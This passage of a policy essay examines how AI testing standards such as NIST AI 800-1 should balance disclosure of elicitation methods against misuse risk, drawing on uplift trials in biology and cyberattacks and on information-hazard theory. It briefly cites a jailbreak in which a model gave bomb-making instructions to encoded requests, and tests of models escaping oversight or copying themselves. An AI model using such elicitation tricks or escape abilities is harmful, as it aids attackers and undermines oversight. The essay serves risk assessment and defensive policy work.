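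Monitoring could reveal added abilities that testers didn't foresee. The report notes that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which can't reproduce everything that happens in real use. But it sets no requirements and mainly lists problems that experts have yet to solve. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents. If NIST provides it, the guidance will probably be more detailed than the report, and NIST will have to decide how fully to describe the misuse that companies should look out for.

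### Requests for more detail and for less

Outside experts commented extensively on the first draft of AI 800-1, including researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. In a long response with the same title as the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues mostly asked NIST to be more specific. They wanted clearer rules on which models the guidelines cover and suggestions on how to estimate risk, including who should make the estimates and how to combine them.

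In the first draft, NIST told developers to set an unacceptable level of misuse risk and compare their risk estimates with it. Schuett and colleagues argued that these estimates were too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. They recommended relying more on capability thresholds, which specify what protections a developer must have once a model can do certain things. In the second draft, NIST asks developers to match each worrying ability to suitable protections, which is closer to this approach. The change makes thorough elicitation more important.

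The GovAI researchers also cited Davidson and colleagues when they warned that other companies can enhance a model after its release. They wanted developers to consider restricting how those companies may adjust it. In its second draft, NIST suggests that developers consider when to allow fine-tuning through their own servers.

Schuett and colleagues' clearest request for secrecy concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They wanted developers of the most capable models to write a safety case before release but "not publish complete safety cases". A full version would probably include trade secrets and material that might endanger the public, such as detailed threat profiles. Developers would therefore prepare several versions and give the most detailed ones to regulators, outside evaluators and companies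 that build on the model. Each developer would also state what information it shares, with whom, and what it withholds.

They also recommended reporting some information directly to the government. If a new model were about to make cyberattacks much easier for criminals, announcing it publicly could do harm, but officials might want to know so that they could strengthen defences first.

These requests for secrecy all concern what developers publish. The GovAI researchers did not ask NIST to remove anything from its own guidelines. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) took much the same position in an earlier GovAI submission, *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order*. They urged developers to create detailed threat models of the most severe risks and asked NIST for further guidance on doing so. They also wanted developers to share their test results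 "unless this would be harmful" but, like NIST, did not say how a developer would decide what counts as harmful.

Other organisations also asked for additions:

- METR wanted expanded guidance on capability elicitation, according to Pulse Augur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*.
- SIIA, a software industry association, wanted technical guidance wherever it exists. Where it doesn't, NIST should label a practice "aspirational".
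- The Center for Data Innovation wanted NIST to address systems in which several AI agents interact and misuse can spread from one to another, as it explained in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

Testers and companies both have reasons to want more detail from NIST. METR tests models and would benefit from an agreed method, while companies want to know exactly what they have to do. Nobody's business depends on asking for less detail. NIST revised its draft in response to the comments, and the second version has a section on elicitation for cyber tests as well as the two appendices, though the published documents don't show which comments led to which changes. NIST did not adopt the proposal for safety cases.

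### How specific the texts are

NIST's wording ranges from a bare outcome to a short procedure, depending on the subject.

| Text | Strengthening a model before a test | Harmful uses to consider |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, main text | States an outcome and names types of technique | Names broad categories and gives a general procedure for writing threat profiles |
| NIST AI 800-1, chemical and biological appendix | Names types of tool and gives a procedure for uplift studies | Names categories of attacker, scenario and task |
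| NIST AI 800-1, cyber appendix | Gives a procedure for choosing a scaffold and names types of tool | Names categories of attacker and attack, and gives a procedure for estimating added harm |
| Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4 | Not its subject, since it covers systems already in use | Includes misuse in one of six monitoring categories |

AI 800-1 contains very little that would help a capable attacker. Its procedures are for running tests and estimating risk, and it describes harmful uses only by category. If NIST deleted the cyber appendix's advice on choosing a scaffold, testers would lose a useful summary, with almost no effect on attackers.

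The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 come from different institutions with different aims, so the restraint in NIST's guideline isn't evidence that they are restrained too.

Hazardous detail is therefore mainly a concern for later editions of AI 800-1, which could replace "maximize model performance" with a required scaffold, a token budget and a set of prompts that worked well on earlier models. The agency would then be publishing the kind of detail that its present guidelines leave to developers' own records.

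## How can a published detail help someone cause harm?

If NIST prescribed an exact method, a few readers could use it to cause harm, even if it was accurate and most of its readers were testers. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. Its examples come mostly from weapons, business and private life, but several of its categories fit the committee's clause about tools.

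### Five routes to harm

The most obvious risk comes from publishing a method. Bostrom uses the term data hazard for specific information that creates a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a testing standard, the equivalent would be a working scaffold with its settings and prompts, which someone could copy without understanding why it works.

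A general idea can be enough to help someone cause harm if they can work out the details. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard and gives the example of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A harmless example is OpenAI's fix for the ARC-AGI-3 software, which was to keep the model's reasoning and summarise old messages. A competent programmer could do that without seeing any code. A committee that deletes the exact settings from a clause but still explains why the method works will mainly hinder beginners.

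Drawing attention to a promising target can add risk even when the target is common knowledge. Someone who wants to do harm has to search many possible methods for one that is likely to work. A table showing which of ten enhancements raised a cyber score the most would shorten that search, even if it contained no instructions. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at focusing on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI models help novices with sensitive biology, and they describe this finding as an attention hazard. They published it anyway, in aggregate form and without operational detail, because they thought hiding it would make preparation harder.

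Hiding something badly also attracts attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A standards committee could make the same mistake by deleting one sentence between the enquiry draft and the final text, because anyone with both versions could see which sentence had worried the experts.

A published detail can also reveal what a developer or a state is able to do. Suppose an annex mentions that a certain model completed a certain kind of attack in testing. Even without the method, readers learn that the attack is possible, and Bostrom notes that this knowledge alone can make others more likely to succeed. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, consider this risk to governments in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. A rival could avoid a known strength, attack a known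 weakness, or act more boldly because it no longer has to guess. An international standards committee faces a similar problem. But Guest and Williams add that governments have sometimes disclosed their capabilities on purpose, with a calming effect. They are also unsure whether unintended disclosure makes developers race harder, since the formal models they cite give conflicting results.

Some facts become dangerous when someone collects them. Bostrom has no separate type for these, but his closest example is that people making biological weapons would draw on research from virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry. In a simpler case, a thief might find a museum's guard shifts in a job advertisement, the position of its loading bay in a planning application and the make of its alarm on the installer's website. Nobody was careless in publishing any of these, but a leaflet that listed all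 three would greatly help the thief, even though it contained nothing new.

Standards routinely collect scattered material. A committee might put the types of tool in one clause, the token budget in a table and the prompts in a reference implementation, and cite papers that explain the rest. A reviewer who checked each sentence separately could approve them all without noticing what they reveal together.

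### What a standard adds to a fact

A method may be more useful in a standard than in a forum post, even if the wording is identical. Public code and papers describe many enhancements, some of which work only in the experiment that produced them. A reader who finds one in a standard knows that experts from several countries have examined it and preferred it to the alternatives. Those experts have done much of the searching that Bostrom describes.

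This endorsement probably matters most to people who can't judge a method for themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which AI models frequently gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials. The researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of the novices who used AI models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A text that specialists had already checked would remove some of that doubt.

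A standard also puts steps in a clear order and defines its terms, so a reader doesn't have to piece a procedure together from papers that use the same word differently. It reaches people who would never read a research paper, through national standards bodies, training courses and the manuals of companies that follow it.

These advantages have limits. By the time a standard appears, a better method may be available in free code, which an expert attacker would use instead. A standard is therefore likely to help most the readers who have enough skill to follow a technical procedure but not enough to choose one.

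### Attackers and defenders

Testers and developers also read standards, and what they learn may prevent more harm than attackers cause by reading them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publication helps one side more than the other. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Several researchers who favoured openness borrowed their arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually publish it after giving the software's maker time to respond.

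A published detail helps attackers more if they would not otherwise have discovered it or heard it from one another, if they can understand and apply it, and if it includes most of what they need. Those who benefit most have enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing ready-made code extends this zone to people with little skill, and publishing a rare scientific insight extends it to experts who lacked only that insight.

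The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether a fix exists and how easily it can be distributed. A programmer can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the patch automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and he said the only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys. Knowledge about making pathogens can be even harder to defend against, because some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against. A country that published its work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped others build bombs without helping anyone protect themselves from them.

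Knowledge of how to strengthen a hosted AI model resembles the software flaw, because the developer's fix reaches every customer at once. With an open-weight model, it is closer to the lock, because the developer can't fix every copy. Any defence has to come from others, such as the owners of the computers an attacker would target.

Timing also favours the attacker. A good testing method protects the public mainly by exposing dangers in the next model before it is released, but an attacker can use the same method on models that people have already downloaded.

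Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this happens more often than in computer security. One reason is that people who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which are harder to change than software. For instance, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open research, so an unfavourable result isn't enough to justify secrecy.

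### When the detail is already public

Supporters of publication can reply that most knowledge about enhancement is already in public code and papers. Davidson and colleagues, for example, took their estimates from published work. It's hard to see how a committee would add much risk by naming a scaffold that anyone can download.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of reply into a procedure. They were writing about open-weight models, and they objected to arguments that a model is dangerous because it can provide dangerous information. What matters is its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to web searches, closed models and older tools. Their procedure has six steps, which also work for a clause in a standard:

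1. Identify who might misuse the clause, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without it.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the clause would add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them too incomplete to show an increased risk from open models, though not necessarily wrong. In their own preliminary analyses, they found that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune the models to depict a specific person and others could then use the result with little skill. They judged the added risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws,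 since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models.

The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, and AI agents have become far better at cyberattacks since then. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved. A standards body might assess a clause once and then leave it in force for five years, so the assessment could become outdated while the clause still applies.

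Shevlane and Dafoe would disagree with part of the marginal-risk argument. They accept that publication matters less when attackers can discover something themselves. But they don't think researchers should excuse a publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that it adds only a little to the existing literature. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten groups could each publish a tenth of a dangerous method and truthfully say they had added very little.

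Both positions have some force, and a committee can use them for different purposes. It can't undo past publications, so it makes sense to count what is already available when estimating the harm from another. But what others may publish next year is a poor excuse for publishing now, especially for a standards body, whose choices influence the whole field. If a standard requires laboratories to publish their scaffolds, many will do so. "Already public" also has to apply to the whole clause, because every item on a list may be easy to find even when the selection, the order and the experts' approval are not.

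### An invented example with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 people would misuse a certain kind of model if they could, and that a standards body has an effective method for strengthening such models in tests. Publishing the method would raise each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, adding 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 expected successes. But laboratories would also use the method, recognise dangerous models sooner and add protections. This would lower each person's chance by 0.2 percentage points, reducing expected successes by 0.4.

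Publishing therefore leads to 0.2 fewer successes than silence. The standards body could also give the method only to approved testers. If none of them leaks it, misusers gain nothing, but some of the testing benefit may be lost because fewer laboratories have the method and outsiders can't check it. If a share *s* of the benefit survives, restriction prevents 0.4*s* successes, which is more than the 0.2 prevented by publishing if *s* is greater than half.

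| Choice | Successes added by misuse of the method | Successes prevented by better testing | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 fewer |
| Restrict, 80% of benefit survives | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 fewer |
| Restrict, 30% of benefit survives | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 fewer |

If 90% of the method is available elsewhere, publishing it adds only a tenth as much harm, or 0.02 successes. Publishing then leads to 0.38 fewer successes than publishing nothing, and restriction is better only if it keeps more than 95% of the testing benefit, which few restricted schemes could do.

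This result assumes that the testers still gain as much as before. If they could also have found 90% of the method elsewhere, the benefit would fall to 0.04 and the break-even share would return to 50%. The true share is probably between these two results, because part of a standard's benefit comes from every laboratory using the same method, which scattered papers can't provide.

Leaks weaken the case for restriction. With the original figures and a one-in-five chance that the method leaks, the expected harm from restriction is 0.04 successes, and the break-even share rises from 50% to 60%.

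An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A rise of 0.1 points for each of 200 people gives the same total as a rise of 2 points for ten people in the Goldilocks zone and none for the other 190. A study of typical novices could easily miss those ten. The example also treats every success as equally bad, which would be a serious mistake if the method made the worst attacks easier but not minor ones.

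### What uplift trials have found

A real committee would have to estimate these chances, and the nearest evidence comes from uplift studies of the kind NIST recommends. Hong and colleagues ran one in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. About half could use only the internet, while the others also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked on five tasks that together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

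The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

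Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. An analysis the team added afterwards combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

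Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Their 57 participants answered difficult questions and worked on programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI models to over 17% with them, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate because it reports a ratio of odds as a ratio of accuracy. The difference from Hong and colleagues' result makes sense if physical skill was the main obstacle in the laboratory. Both groups in Hong's study named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

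The two biology studies also suggest how a published enhancement method might matter. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Hong and colleagues suspect the same of their participants, since heavier use of the models did not predict better results. Good advice on elicitation might help such users get more out of the models. Neither study tested this, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of what happens when people add scaffolding and tools.

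The evidence on cyberattacks changed within a month. In May 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published a randomised trial it had run for AISI, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models from 2025. The gains in completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. The novices benefited most on the opening questions, perhaps because AI taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief, 2026) reports the opposite pattern across skill levels in a hacking competition, using figures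 from the company that ran it.

Four weeks later, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer Claude models on the same challenges using Claude Code, the commercial agent software. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of cybersecurity. Nobody was defending the target systems, and the follow-up did not compare groups of people. Because both the models and the software had changed since the trial, the gain can't be attributed to either alone. But it required no secret method, so for these tasks an attacker would have learned little from a standard that named a good scaffold beyond what a software company already advertised.

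The models in these trials are now old, and the pace of change is hard to estimate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised this estimate to 4.7 months.

The trials measure the effect of having a model, not of publishing a standard. To measure the effect of publishing, researchers would have to give everyone the same model and only half of them the text, preferably with a harmless task that needs similar skills. One result in Zhang and colleagues' study happens to come fairly close. The researchers gave every participant the key published paper for a long virology problem, and people with AI models did no better than those without. The researchers suspect this was because participants no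 longer had to find the right source. However, some models refused to help with this problem, and the participants' instructions were missing a section by mistake. Nobody attempted the problem without the paper, so the study can't show how much difference the paper made.

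## Which details are dangerous to publish and which are safe?

Nobody has measured how much a published standard helps misusers, so a committee has to judge each detail by reasoning. Most of what a testing standard needs is safe to publish, including the outcome a test must reach, the types of tool, the token budget, the statistical rules and the thresholds. A smaller number of details are dangerous because they give readers a working way to make a model better at a task that leads to severe harm, or explain how to get past the hardest part of an attack. Researchers mostly agree about the extremes, but the committee's clause about tools falls in between.

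### Three views on what to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) takes the most relaxed view of standards. It compares four areas of safety research by whether joint work would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology or create an opening for sabotage. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider "protocols", a category that includes standards, one of the two areas that are easier to share, because a protocol records what the parties already know and nobody learns much from the others.

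They add that the risk depends on the protocol's subject and level of detail. Detailed best practices on national security could expose secrets, for example, but rivals could avoid that subject and still cooperate on others. They also think protocols that state outcomes instead of actions are better suited to intergovernmental work.

Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about evaluation methods. They consider elicitation techniques "particularly sensitive" because people can use them directly to improve a system. Their example is telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers use it to find out what a model can do, and some developers now build it into their products.

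A testing standard is both a protocol and an evaluation method, so it falls into both a low-risk category and a sensitive one. The argument about shared knowledge also needs adjusting for a published standard, because every expert in a working group may know a technique that almost nobody outside it has heard of. Bucknall and colleagues asked whether one party would learn something from another, but a standards committee has to ask what any reader could learn.

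*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American AI safety institutes consider two questions before sharing information with their counterparts in other countries. The first is whether the information includes anything sensitive or proprietary, and the second is whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. The paper recommends sharing by default if both answers are no, and withholding the information for now if either is yes. Unclear cases fall into a "gray area" that needs individual decisions.

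Thurnherr recommends sharing evaluation standards by default, such as which models to test and how. Detailed evaluation methods, including test tasks and elicitation techniques, are in the gray area. Sharing them would let more institutes run the tests, but a leak could help someone bring out the dangerous abilities the tests were meant to reveal. The committee's clause could belong to either group, depending on its wording. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and recommends splitting them up.

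Thurnherr is writing for government institutes. If sharing a method with a few friendly agencies requires careful thought, publishing it requires at least as much.

Guest and Williams distinguish spreading information about how to build more dangerous systems from revealing how capable existing systems are. Publishing a scaffold's settings helps others reproduce an ability, while publishing a test score only shows that a model has it. A standard can also reveal abilities indirectly. If it requires extra tests only when a model shows early signs of being dangerous, outsiders who learn that a company has begun those tests have reason to think its latest model showed such signs.

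Guest and Williams regard governance frameworks for testing, such as how much access auditors should have and how to keep them independent, as a low-risk subject. Methods for testing offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, are more sensitive because testers often use prompting or fine-tuning to make the capability more likely to appear. Guest and Williams are less worried about tests of whether a model could escape human oversight, since a rival would have little use for a model that nobody controls. But they admit that METR's methods for testing whether a model can copy itself might help people build better agents.

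Although none of these papers is about publishing to the whole world, they all support publishing the general framework of a testing standard and give reasons to hesitate before publishing methods that bring out dangerous abilities.

### Why the same method serves testers and misusers

A model's score on a task depends partly on its configuration, meaning the prompts, tools, scaffold and token budget. Testers try different configurations and keep the best one to find out the most a model can do, and misusers can do the same to get it to complete a harmful task. If the test task closely resembles the harmful one, a configuration that works well for the tester will probably work well for the misuser.

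A more realistic test produces a more dangerous method. Testers could avoid this by using tasks that have little in common with real attacks, but they would then learn little about real attacks.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, suggests that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them", could be sensitive to share. Testing is hard to separate from eliciting, because a test with little elicitation may miss a capability altogether. The paper mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users wrote their requests in an unusual code. People discovered this only after the model's release. A tester who found it earlier would have had an important safety result and, until the developer fixed the problem,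 a method of misuse.

Much of any testing method does nothing to strengthen a model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Nine of them concern how testers built and scored the test. Developers should report how many questions they used, who wrote the answers, whether graders knew if a person or a model had written a response, and how often graders disagreed. This information helps readers decide whether to believe a result, and it is no use to someone who wants to misuse a model.

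Developers also often test a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and customers of a hosted model can't obtain that version. A configuration that works on it may fail on the released one. This is much less reassuring for open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them to stop refusing. Even then, the fine-tuned model may not perform like the tester's version, since McCaslin and colleagues note that models without safeguards sometimes score lower, perhaps because the extra training damaged their abilities.

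### Five questions about a detail

The harm that a published detail adds depends on how bad the harm is, how much the detail improves someone's chance of causing it and how long that improvement lasts. A committee can turn this into five questions:

1. Does the detail concern a severe harm?
2. Is it new to the public?
3. Does it remove the step that stops most misusers?
4. Can defenders fix the weakness?
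5. Can anyone undo the publication?

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can settle the case. If a detail helps only with transcribing letters, the committee can publish it without considering the remaining questions. If a detail concerns a severe harm but has been public for years in the same form, withholding it will rarely achieve much, unless including it in the standard would single it out or endorse it.

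McCaslin and colleagues use similar tests in their examples of information that developers shouldn't have to publish. The examples are detailed information about acquiring chemical or biological weapons, about carrying out critical parts of an attack, and about particular pathogens if that information "is not widely known". Limiting the second example to critical parts matters because a detail about an easy part may hardly help an attacker.

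Suppose an attack has three steps that must all succeed, and an attacker has a 90% chance at the first, 90% at the second and 2% at the third. If the steps are independent, the attack's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 1.6%. A perfect guide to the first step would raise this only to 1.8%, while a modest guide that raised the third step from 2% to 20% would raise it to about 16%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a clause's danger depends more on how much it helps with the hardest step than on how much technical detail it contains.

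To answer the third question, the committee needs to know what currently stops attackers. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, physical skill seemed to be a large obstacle, so text that improved a model's answers might not have helped those novices much. A trained biologist could face a different obstacle. The committee should therefore ask the question separately for each kind of attacker in its threat model and take the worst answer seriously.

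The last two questions are separate because a weakness can be fixable even when the text describing it is permanent. Nobody can take back a standard once people have copied it, but the developer of a hosted model can often block a published method so that it no longer works.

A method for adding capabilities to an open-weight model usually keeps working on every old copy of the model. A detail that a committee could reasonably publish for hosted models may therefore be unsafe to publish for open-weight ones.

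A committee can't solve this by limiting a clause to hosted models, because readers can try the method on any model they have downloaded. An open-weight model released three years later may be good enough for it to work. Unless the method depends on a particular company's product, it is safer to assume that somebody will eventually use it on a model that nobody can correct.

McCaslin and colleagues consider information about elicitation particularly important for open-weight models, because other people are likely to enhance these models considerably over time. The public has the best reason to demand thorough testing of the models for which a published method would be most dangerous. Developers can ease this conflict by reporting how hard they tried to elicit capabilities and what result they got, without giving the configuration that produced it.

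### Verdicts on common kinds of detail

The five questions give fairly clear answers for some kinds of detail, but for others the answer depends on the subject or on a judgement experts disagree about.

| Detail | Verdict | Main reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General enhancement methods | Publish | They serve many harmless purposes and are mostly public | Only for powerful new methods |
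| Combinations of specialist tools | Name the types, but withhold working combinations for severe harms | Finding the right combination may be the hardest step | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| Fine-tuning data for hazardous fields | Withhold the data, but describe its size and general kind | People can use the data without understanding it, on any open-weight model | No serious case for full publication |
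| Test tasks | Publish the format and a redacted example, but withhold hazardous questions and answers | The answers can serve as instructions or training data | Yes, for harmless substitute tasks |
| Threat models in outline | Publish | They name attackers and routes that are already familiar | Little |
| Threat models step by step | Withhold the critical steps | They identify the main obstacles and may explain how to overcome them | Yes |
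| Overall test results | Usually publish, after any urgent protections are in place | They reveal an ability without spreading it | Yes, on timing |
| Results for each separate enhancement | Withhold for severe harms | They show which additions are worth copying | Yes |
| Thresholds | Publish | They don't make a model stronger, and outsiders need them to judge a developer's decisions | Little |

General enhancement methods, such as scaffolding and larger token budgets, are already public and can't be withdrawn, but they aren't specific to anything harmful. There is no agreed answer on whether to publish a powerful new method that improves nearly everything a model does, including the most dangerous tasks. But a standards body has little reason to be the first to publish such a method, because a standard is supposed to record established practice.

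In biology, combining tools is more dangerous than a list of the separate tools would suggest. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that aren't readily apparent when testers examine either alone. A standard should therefore require tests of combinations, but it doesn't have to say which one worked best, since that would give readers the result of a search they might not have been able to carry out. The case for secrecy is weaker for cyberattacks, since the agents in RAND's follow-up needed no secret method, though harder attacks against defended systems may be different.

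Publication rules should be strictest for fine-tuning data. A person who copies a scaffold still has to install it and connect it to the right tools, but a good set of training examples can teach a model the skill directly. The same data may also work on later, better models. A testing standard can recommend that laboratories try fine-tuning, and even specify how many examples to use, without including them.

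Test tasks can also be dangerous to publish. Several hundred hazardous questions with expert answers could make a good training set as well as a good test. Even without training on them, someone misusing a model could use them to check whether a change had improved it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly warn that a quantitative test of a dangerous capability could guide someone trying to develop that capability.

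McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish at least one question and answer from each test, but allow them to redact the dangerous parts. They give an invented example with the name of the pathogen, the genetic changes and the laboratory steps removed. Readers can still see the kind of task, the length of the removed passages and how difficult the question was compared with the others. They can tell from this whether a test was trivial, but they can't check the answer.

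The dispute over test tasks is mostly about harmless ones. Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on benchmarks offers few opportunities for sabotage. Song and colleagues want evaluation materials kept secure so that developers can't tailor their models to them. That is a good reason to withhold some questions, even ones about arithmetic, but it is unrelated to misuse. A committee that withholds questions should say whether it is doing so to prevent tailoring or to prevent misuse.

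For threat models, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state at least the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI abilities that would help. One of their invented examples involves a small group with no more than undergraduate scientific training and about $15,000, and assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major obstacle. Publishing an outline like this lets outsiders judge whether a test is relevant, and an attacker learns very little from it.

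*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies, and its criteria reward companies for publishing their risk models with potentially dangerous information redacted. One company scored 10% on this measure, and the graders wanted it to publish a step-by-step path from the model's help to the eventual harm. The request is reasonable, because a vague threat model can hide weak analysis. But the explanation of which obstacle the model removes is often the most useful part for a critic, and it is also the part an attacker would most like to read. A fair compromise is to publish the names of the stages and the reasons for worrying about them, but withhold the method for completing the critical ones.

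A test's overall results are less sensitive than its methods, but it matters when they are published. Thurnherr puts results that institutes share before a model's release in the most restricted category, partly because they could help a company's competitors, and moves them to the gray area after release. If the results reveal a severe danger, a short delay also gives defenders time to act. Withholding them permanently would be hard to justify, because the public would never learn what testers had found.

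Breaking a result down by enhancement is riskier. Like NIST, McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to do this through ablation experiments. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes the good point that this kind of openness could help a wider range of experts find flaws in the methods and suggest improvements. Laboratories could publish such comparisons for harmless tasks that need similar skills. For the hazardous task itself, they could publish the total gain without saying how much each enhancement contributed.

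Thresholds are among the safest numbers for a standard to publish. Song and colleagues think even competitors may want to share them. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, while a higher score calls for more testing. An attacker who doesn't have the test questions learns almost nothing from the 60% figure. A developer might try to keep its model's score just below the threshold, but publishing the threshold in advance stops the developer from choosing a more convenient one after seeing the results.

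Some details will remain uncertain after all five questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes that developers share information about biological tests more widely only when their confidence is high. That caution is sensible where a mistake could contribute to a pandemic. But the rule should not apply to every subject, because committees are seldom highly confident and would withhold details that could never cause serious harm.

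### One clause at three levels of detail

Graded disclosure is already familiar from proposals for outside testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels for the information that developers could give to evaluators. A standards committee can grade its clause about tools in a similar way. The following wording is invented, and the least detailed version states only an outcome:

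> The laboratory shall show that its result is close to the best that a user could obtain by adding tools to the model.

An assessor checking whether a laboratory has followed the standard can use this clause to demand an explanation, but has no clear basis for rejecting a bad one. Two laboratories could test the same model with very different token budgets, get very different results and both claim to have followed the clause. A misuser learns only that tools can make models more capable, which is common knowledge.

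The second version names categories and sets a budget:

> The laboratory shall test the model with web search, code execution, file storage and specialist software for the subject. It shall allow at least 50 million tokens per attempt and at least ten attempts per task.

The assessor can now check the logs and reject a laboratory that stopped at 2 million tokens or never gave the model specialist software. The requirement is also affordable. At AISI's average of about $10 per run at the 50-million-token limit, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost roughly $10,000. Results from different laboratories would still not be fully comparable, because one might choose a much better scaffold than another.

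This version slightly helps someone who wants to misuse a model, because it confirms that a large budget and repeated attempts are worthwhile and names the types of tool to try. But much the same information is already available in published research and ordinary product advertising. The clause doesn't identify the specialist software or explain how to make the model use it well.

The third version would give the exact configuration, including the name and version of the scaffold, its settings, the prompts, the specialist programs and the order in which to use them. An assessor could then repeat the test and expect nearly the same result. It would also be much easier to compare laboratories and to catch one that had invented its figures.

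For hazardous biology, the third version would help someone intent on misuse far more than the second, because they could copy it. For a test of arithmetic or letter transcription, the same level of detail would be harmless, and the committee should probably publish it.

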